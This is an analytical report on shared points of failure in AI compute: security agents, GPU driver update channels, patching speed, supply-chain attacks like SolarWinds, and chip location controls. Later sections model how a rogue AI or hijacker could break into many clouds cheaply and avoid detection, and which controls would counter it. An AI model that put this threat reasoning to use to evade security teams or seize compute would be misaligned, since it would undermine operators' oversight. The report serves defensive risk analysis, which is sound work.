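CoreWeave is the clearest case of an AI cloud with CrowdStrike's sensor on its GPU servers. According to CrowdStrike, CoreWeave first installed the sensor on 10% of its worker machines to check that it did not slow them down, then extended it to the rest within three weeks. CrowdStrike's *Securing the Generative AI Boom* (2023) adds that Kubernetes installed the sensor automatically on each new worker machine. CoreWeave's trial could not test the channel files that CrowdStrike would release later.

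CoreWeave may have changed its setup since 2023. It announced a wider partnership with CrowdStrike in November 2025, but CrowdStrike (2025) describes it only in general terms. Another neocloud, Nebius, made an agreement with CrowdStrike in March 2026. According to CrowdStrike (2026), the agreement lets customers of both companies extend their existing protection to the work they run at Nebius. That does not mean CrowdStrike's sensor runs on all of Nebius's own hosts.

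Little is publicly known about the agents that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle use on their GPU hosts. Amazon's minimal Nitro hypervisor has no obvious place for an outside company's agent, but customers can still install agents inside their own virtual machines, and a faulty update to one of those agents would stop their work.

If the smaller clouds all ran the same agent on every server, a faulty update would stop roughly a quarter of the world's accelerators at most. Owners other than the five largest US companies and the Chinese companies had about 24% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An outage of most accelerators would also have to hit machines at the largest companies, through agents run by those companies or their customers.

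A security agent can stop a server's work without crashing the server. CoreWeave's head of security told CrowdStrike that its sensor often kills a suspicious program before his staff can react. If a new detection rule mistakenly matched a common AI training program, the sensor could shut that program down on every machine while Linux kept running normally. Moving security software out of the kernel would not prevent this.

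### Who can change the driver

Nvidia's driver is on far more accelerators than any security agent is likely to be, but the cloud company or its customer usually decides whether to update it. If Nvidia could replace the driver everywhere at once, as CrowdStrike could replace its channel files, one mistake might stop most of the world's AI compute.

| Update | Who decides when it takes effect |
|---|---|
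| CrowdStrike's channel files in July 2024 | CrowdStrike |
| Driver managed by Nvidia's GPU Operator | The cluster's operator |
| Driver on CoreWeave's Kubernetes service | CoreWeave and the customer |
| Automatic driver installation on Google's Kubernetes service | Google, if the customer turns it on |

NVIDIA's GPU Operator manages drivers on Kubernetes clusters. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Driver Upgrades*, an upgrade begins when an administrator changes the driver version in the cluster's settings. By default, the tool then upgrades one server at a time, tests the new driver before giving the server more work, and keeps no more than 25% of the servers out of service. In NVIDIA's example, one server takes about four minutes. At that rate, upgrading 1,000 servers would take nearly three days, enough time for an administrator to notice crashes and pause the process. However, administrators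 can remove these limits, and a fault that appears only after weeks of heavy use could still go unnoticed during the upgrade.

CoreWeave's *About GPU driver management in CKS* shows how a cloud company can become the central channel for driver updates. Customers can choose between several major driver versions, and by default smaller updates wait until the customer applies a change. But when CoreWeave withdrew support for version 535 in July 2026, it said it would move customers to newer versions itself. Customers may therefore get a new driver without choosing when, though CoreWeave makes that decision, not Nvidia.

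A choice of driver versions gives limited protection because most customers have little reason to leave the default. According to the same page, version 580 is the default on almost every type of GPU server that CoreWeave offers, from the A100 to the GB300. CoreWeave advises against one of the alternatives, version 595, because of its bugs and vulnerabilities. A flaw in version 580 could therefore be present on much of the fleet, even though no single company can push a new driver to all of it.

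Google can also install drivers for its customers. According to Google Cloud's *Run GPUs in GKE Standard node pools*, the driver depends on the version of Google's Kubernetes service, unless the customer installs it manually. Google quotes an executive at the AI developer AI21 as saying that AI21 uses automatic installation for all its AI work. If Google chose a bad driver, it could therefore affect many customers, but Nvidia chips make up only about a fifth of Google's fleet, or 5% of the world's AI compute.

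Nvidia does have a newer link to its customers' machines called Fleet Intelligence, which uses an agent on each server to report the condition of the GPUs to Nvidia's cloud. It became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). The neoclouds Lambda and IREN gave feedback on an early version. Installation is optional. Nvidia says the agent only reads data and cannot change the host's settings, and it publishes the agent's code so that others can check. Fleet Intelligence therefore lets Nvidia monitor its customers' fleets but not update them. Nvidia also says its GPUs contain no kill switches or backdoors.

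Another Nvidia product, DOCA Argus, runs security monitoring on BlueField network cards and, according to Nvidia, needs no agent on the server. A mistake in its detection software should be less likely to crash the host's kernel. But the cards also carry the server's network traffic, so a faulty update that disabled a card could still cut the server off from the network. Operators who replaced several companies' agents with Argus would also depend on Nvidia for security monitoring.

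### The deliberate counterpart

In the SolarWinds attack, intruders deliberately used an update channel to spread malicious code, later named SUNBURST. They hid it in updates that went out between March and June 2020 for Orion, SolarWinds' program for monitoring computer networks. *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, attributes the attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

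Krebs on Security (2020) reported that SolarWinds had about 33,000 Orion customers and said in December 2020 that fewer than 18,000 of them might have installed the malicious version. SolarWinds later explained that the 18,000 figure counted downloads, so the number of installations was lower, though the exact number is unknown. It estimated that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST, or about 0.6% of those who downloaded it. The US government counted roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies, according to SecurityWeek.

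Part of the gap has a technical explanation. The Record reports that some customers never installed the update, while others ran it on isolated networks. SUNBURST had to contact the attackers' server for instructions, so it was harmless where it could not reach that server.

The larger reason was probably that the attackers did not want to exploit everyone. GAO says they selected a small group of valuable targets, mainly for espionage. Each additional break-in would have raised the risk of detection. They went unnoticed for about eight months after the first malicious updates, until the security company FireEye found an intrusion in its own systems in November 2020.

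The number of victims is also uncertain. Six federal agencies had too few records to determine what had happened on their networks, according to the GAO findings quoted by House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022). GAO also warned that the attackers might still have hidden access to some networks.

The 0.6% figure is not a good estimate of the share of an AI cloud that a malicious update could compromise, because the SolarWinds attackers chose which networks to enter. A thief who wanted the best AI models would also pick a few targets, which would help keep the theft secret. A hijacker would have to use many machines at once and would lose that secrecy. Blocking outgoing connections from a training cluster would hinder both of them, but would do less against an attacker who only wanted an outage, because code can crash a machine without instructions from outside. For an attack of that kind,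 the number of installations would be a better guide to the damage than the number of networks the SolarWinds attackers entered.

The attack is also a warning about monitoring tools such as Fleet Intelligence. Orion was a monitoring program, and customers installed the malicious code because it came from SolarWinds itself. A promise that an agent only reads data does not cover a version that an attacker has altered.

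### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike fixed the immediate fault within weeks. It added the missing length check on 25 July 2024, and two days later began using a tool that compares the number of inputs in the definition with the number in the code. It planned to send the fix to older versions of the sensor by 9 August and to correct the validator by 19 August. It also began testing every new set of patterns in the program that reads them, and hired two outside companies to review the sensor's code.

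The more important changes were to how CrowdStrike releases files. It now sends new patterns to a small group of machines first and checks for problems before sending them to larger groups. Customers can also choose where and when to install them. A cloud could use this control to try each file on a few GPU servers first, as CoreWeave did with the original sensor, but it would then be slower to detect the newest attacks.

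In November 2024 Microsoft announced a feature that can send repairs over the internet to Windows computers that fail to start, and it released the feature for Windows 11 in 2025. It also began requiring security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually. In July 2025 it started a private trial of a system that lets their products run outside the Windows kernel. CrowdStrike had said after the outage that it would move more of its sensor out of the kernel as Windows allowed, but that much work remained before a security product could work without a kernel driver. Microsoft's changes do not protect Linux hosts, where Simpson was still tracing crashes to CrowdStrike's kernel module in November 2025.

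## Whether patching and deliberate separation can keep pace

Gradual releases protect computers from a faulty update, but they also delay fixes for existing flaws. AI clouds face the same trade-off with GPU software, and every fix also interrupts expensive work.

### What it takes to patch a GPU fleet

An operator has to test a new Nvidia driver before installing it. The driver must work with customers' programs, the GPUs' firmware and the software that manages the links between GPUs. Some faults appear only on one type of server or after days of heavy use.

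On each server, the operator then blocks new jobs and waits for running ones to finish or save their progress. Every program using the GPUs has to stop, because Linux can't replace a driver that is in use. After installation, a test job checks the GPUs before normal work resumes. A fix to the host's kernel usually requires restarting the whole server, and a firmware fix may require cutting the power, as on the DGX H100.

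All of this takes only about four minutes on one machine in NVIDIA's example. Upgrading is harder during a large training run, because thousands of GPUs work on each step together and the loss of one server can halt them all. If an operator without spare servers upgraded 1,000 machines one at a time, a single run could stop 1,000 times. The lab loses less time if it saves its progress, stops once and upgrades everything together. But a bad driver then reaches the whole cluster at once, unless the operator catches it first on a separate test cluster.

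If each such stop lasted two hours, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would lose $600,000 of computing time per stop, at the earlier assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. Monthly stops would take 24 hours a year, or about 0.3% of the cluster's time. A large lab can afford that, so downtime alone does not explain why many machines stay unpatched for months.

AI clouds rarely publish their patching times, so the evidence is indirect. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities once patches were available. CISA gave federal agencies 21 days to fix the AMI firmware flaw. Nanos and colleagues found software on one AI cloud that was more than two years out of date. Servers can therefore stay exposed for weeks or years even when a patch takes only minutes to install on each one, because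 operators also have to learn of the fix, test it and agree on a time with their customers.

### How quickly the exposure falls

A simple model of *U*, the share of reachable machines that are still unpatched, uses a half-life. If operators patch half of the remaining machines every *h* days, the share still open *t* days after the fix comes out is:

**U = 2^(−t/h)**

After 30 days, 23% of the machines are still unpatched if the half-life is 14 days, and 71% if it is 60 days. Both half-lives are invented, though the longer one is close to Verizon's figure. The last two columns of the table assume the worst case, in which every Nvidia accelerator has the flaw (*S* = 65%) and an attacker can reach all of them (*R* = 100%).

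| Half-life | Open after 30 days | Open after 90 days | Time until under half of the world's accelerators are exposed | Time until under 1% are exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 23% | 1.2% | 5 days | 84 days |
| 60 days | 71% | 35% | 23 days | 361 days |

Even with slow patching, a flaw can no longer disable most accelerators within about three weeks of the fix's release. An attacker who wants an outage that large has to strike before the fix comes out or very soon after. The extreme hijacking case, in which 1% of accelerators is enough, stays possible for nearly three months with fast patching and for a year with slow patching.

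Patching in real fleets is less smooth than this curve. Microsoft owns roughly a quarter of all Nvidia computing power, so one decision there can move *U* by 25 percentage points in a few days. A few careless operators can also leave chips unpatched for a long time. If the owners of 80% of the affected chips patch with a half-life of 14 days and the rest with one of 60 days, 8% of the chips are still unpatched after 90 days, and almost nine-tenths of those belong to the slow group. That 8% would be about 5% of the world's accelerators.

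In the model, time starts when the fix is released. Before then, *U* is 1 for anyone who already knows about the flaw. After the breach at NHN Cloud, for instance, other operators could not tell whether a fix had been released.

### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

AI has greatly increased the number of flaws people find. By mid-November 2026, the year's count of recorded vulnerabilities had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to the French technology site Clubic. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited flaws, attributes most of the increase to AI. Mid-year figures were already more than 46% above forecast, and changes in how organisations report flaws also contributed to the rise, according to APNIC's summary, *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026).

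Attackers use very few of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* identified 495 that were first known to be exploited in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of those published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* counted roughly 200 exploited within 31 days of publication, about the same as the 194 in the first half of 2025 and the 196 in 2024.

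However, most of the year's surge came after June. If the 495 exploited flaws were 1.4% of the total, about 35,000 flaws appeared in the first six months, or 5,900 a month. Passing 100,000 by mid-November required more than 14,000 a month after that. Clubic still gives an exploited share of about 1.4%. If that holds for all 100,000, attackers have exploited about 1,400 flaws, nearly three times as many as by the end of June. But the 1.4% may simply be the figure from the first half of the year.

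Defenders also have less time. The median delay between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. In a fleet with a 60-day patching half-life, 25% of machines are still unpatched after 120 days, but 40% are after 80. With a 14-day half-life, the share rises only from 0.3% to 1.9%, so faster attacks hurt slow operators most. About 23% of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's data were already under attack when they became public, so even the fastest operator would have patched them after attacks began.

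VulnCheck thinks that frontier models currently help defenders strengthen software more than they help attackers find flaws first. Its evidence is that attackers are known to have exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%. But the count includes only flaws whose finders made them public and disclosed that they used AI. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to do either, so the count would miss the flaws most relevant to VulnCheck's claim, those that attackers find first.

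Finding a flaw protects no one until somebody fixes it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses the company's models to look for flaws in widely used software, had produced more than 23,000 findings by mid-2026, of which 126 had become published CVEs. In November, VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of these flaws and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, which means about 4% of the total were fixed. The ledger may lag behind actual repairs, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and someone has to check each report, write a fix and make sure the fix breaks nothing.

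Such a backlog is also dangerous because anyone who stole the unpublished reports would have a list of working leads, and an attacker with a similar model could find many of the same flaws independently.

AI cloud operators can repair many flaws with a single installation. For example, one new driver version could fix all the driver flaws in Nvidia's September 2026 bulletin that applied to an operator's machines. The disruption from patching depends much more on the number of releases than on the number of flaws each one repairs. So a supplier that uses AI to find flaws in bulk could make its product much safer without adding downtime, provided it releases the fixes together. But if fixes wait for the next scheduled release, the flaws stay open until then.

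### What AI can now do to a network

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two OpenAI models had solved a much harder test called Zero Energy, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute spent five months building the test network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier tests, it contained no weak path for the models to find.

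The table uses figures from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Besides running known tools, the two successful models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired tools of their own. The institute had not seen this behavior in its earlier networks.

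The conditions favoured the attacker, because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). For a rogue AI, the missing security team matters more than the disabled safeguards. A rogue AI would not be working through a public product, where those safeguards apply, but a real cloud's security team could notice an intruder and disconnect the affected machines within those 15 hours.

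GPT-6 Astra did less well when the security company Irregular tested it on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. Finding a new way into a hypervisor that Amazon or Google has hardened for years is probably more like those challenges than like breaking into an ordinary company network.

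The vulnerability counts and these tests don't show that an attacker could compromise several real clouds at once. VulnCheck counts exploited flaws, not compromised machines. Zero Energy was a single network, and the models did not have to keep control of it while defenders tried to remove them. Still, at $168 per network, 50 attacks would cost only $8,400. An AI that could break into real clouds this cheaply could look for a different way into each, so it would not need them to share a flaw. The attacker's skill would then be the shared cause of the failures, and using different software in each cloud would offer much less protection.

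Attacking many clouds gives defenders more chances to notice. Suppose each cloud has a 20% chance of detecting an intruder on the first day. The attacker's chance of staying hidden that day falls from 80% in one cloud to 11% across ten. Detection helps the other clouds only if the one that detects the attack warns them quickly and in enough detail for them to look for the same thing. NHN Cloud's public notice did not provide that much detail.

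### Remedies and their costs

Staged updates are the easiest protection against a faulty release. If a cloud installs a new driver on 1% of its servers and waits a week, a driver that crashes within that week disables only 1% of the fleet. But the other servers stay exposed for an extra week to the flaws that the driver fixes. If operators patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 14 days, that delay raises the share still vulnerable after 30 days from 23% to 32%. Operators can reduce this exposure by waiting a week for routine releases but only a few hours when attackers are already using a flaw. However, developers write emergency fixes in the greatest hurry, and those fixes can be faulty, as were the updates that Intel withdrew after Meltdown and Spectre.

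Replacing containers with virtual machines as the barrier between customers would have blocked the most reliable attacks on the Container Toolkit, or at least forced the attacker to find a second flaw. Each virtual machine needs its own operating system and copy of the driver, which uses memory and makes it slower to start. The bigger drawback arises when customers need only part of a GPU. Ten customers who each need a quarter of a GPU fit on three GPUs if they share, but need ten if each virtual machine gets a whole one. A cloud can avoid that waste with Nvidia's vGPU software, but then it depends on the program with the most severe flaw in the September bulletin. Virtual machines are also an imperfect barrier, as the KVM flaw at DigitalOcean showed. Frontier labs that rent whole servers would gain little from the switch.

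Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most memory errors automatically. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities over six years as its developers moved new code to such languages. Nvidia's driver would probably benefit too, since the September flaws included many memory errors. But Security NEXT also lists faulty access controls among those flaws, and these can occur in any language. The Container Toolkit escapes that Wiz found weren't memory errors either, so Rust would not have stopped them.

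Rewriting a large driver takes a lot of work, and new code brings new mistakes. Linux developers are already writing Nova, a Rust driver for Nvidia GPUs, but it relies on the same Nvidia firmware inside the chip. A cloud that switched to Nova would still share that firmware with every other Nvidia customer.

A hardware root of trust checks firmware before it runs, as Google's Titan chip does. This would make it harder for a hijacker to stay on a machine after the owner wipes it, and it can also give the owner a signed record of what ran at startup. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia began developing Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust, in 2022. Such checks can't detect a mistake in genuine firmware, or a malicious version that the supplier's own system has signed, as happened to LiteLLM's software in October.

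Caliptra only helps on chips that include it, so owners have to buy new hardware. That is less of an obstacle in AI than elsewhere. If AI computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips bought in the next two years will provide 84% of it by the end of that period. But the same growth could make Caliptra a wider monoculture than Nvidia's. Its first instructions are permanently part of the chip, so a mistake could affect several manufacturers' accelerators and last until owners replaced the hardware. Caliptra's design is open, so all of those manufacturers can search for such mistakes before production.

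Keeping reserve compute on a different stack is the most expensive remedy, and the only one here intended for when the others have failed. A developer with a million H100s that kept an idle reserve equivalent to a tenth of them would give up about $2.6 billion of computing time a year, at $3 per chip-hour. It could recover most of this by using the reserve for experiments that it can stop at short notice. It would also need skilled engineers to keep its models working on both kinds of chip. Anthropic already has to do this kind of work because it uses Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips for its normal operations.

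Using different chips does not by itself make a reserve independent. If the reserve and the main system share a Kubernetes version, security agent or administrator accounts, one attack can still take down both. A reserve helps mainly in an outage, and if it holds copies of the same models, it gives a thief a second place to steal them.

Separation inside a cloud avoids some of these drawbacks, because the operator can keep the same software and remove unnecessary connections between machines. Zhang and colleagues assume that a coordinator for each region has a complete inventory of what software every machine runs and how vulnerable it is. Many operators lack such an inventory, and an intruder who took over the coordinator would learn where all the weak points were. Simpler measures, such as separate credentials and management networks for each cluster, don't require an inventory. They slow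 administration, but they would help against a wide range of flaws, including ones nobody has found yet.

### The dispute over built-in chip controls

Some proposals would add a new shared component to AI chips. The US Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China by making it possible to verify where exported chips are. Its three options for verification are inspections of data centres, statements from the companies that hold the chips, and signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

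The third option is also called ping-based verification. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip and measures how long a signed reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from a chip no more than 150 kilometres away. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

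Supporters of location checks argue that the United States has little idea where its chips go once they leave the country. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) adds that developers have already demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia H100s. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* also argues on economic grounds that, without location checks, the government can either restrict exports broadly, which pushes buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling. With checks, it could allow more exports and send its few inspectors where something looks wrong.

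The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott became the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but this year's was not yet law as of 4 December. If it passes, the Commerce Department will have to set rules for tracking exported AI chips, either by checking their location or by monitoring inventories.

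In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, Nvidia opposed hardware that could disable a GPU remotely without its user's knowledge and consent, arguing that a permanent control of this kind is a single point of failure. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, Nvidia used the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US encryption chip with built-in government access, as a warning. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, because China's internet regulator had just accused it of hiding a backdoor in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market.

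Nvidia's argument against remote disabling is strong. A control that worked on every chip would have a high *S* by design. *R* would also be high, because the command channel would have to reach the chips. If the mechanism was part of the hardware, owners could not patch it. Anyone who stole the command key or found a flaw in the mechanism could cause an outage that would otherwise be very hard to achieve. The control might also spread beyond exported chips, because a manufacturer may find it cheaper to build one design for every market.

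The objection is weaker against the Chip Security Act, which has different requirements. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or a geofencing mechanism, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The organisation describes this as an explicit ban, but the quoted clause only prevents the law from requiring such controls, so a manufacturer could still add them voluntarily. A mechanism that only checks location could leak information or report a false position if compromised, but it would not stop the chip from working.

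Nvidia's position has also shifted. Democratic representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could implement the tracking. In March 2026, Nvidia's industry association had called the same measures potentially infeasible. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account. On 30 November, it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its previously optional monitoring tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The company gave no start date.

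EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. These would represent 0.5% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025 if they were all H100s, and about 1.3% if they were all B200s. Nvidia prefers software that the user controls to fixed hardware, and a flaw in software is easier to repair. But operators who have to run the agent cannot remove it as a precaution, and a corrupted update could reach many companies at once.

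A remote switch could help the owners in one situation, when a hijacker has taken over only a small share of the world's accelerators. If the share were 5%, turning those chips off would reduce the hijacking to an outage, and the owners would still have the other 95%. Owners with staff on site can already do this by cutting the power, so the switch would add most when the people holding the chips refuse to cooperate, as with smuggled chips. Giving each owner a separate key would limit the damage from one stolen key, but not from a flaw in the mechanism that checks the keys. The bill's other two options, inspections and company statements, add no code to the chips and so no shared flaw, but they depend on honest companies and on an export control agency with very few staff.
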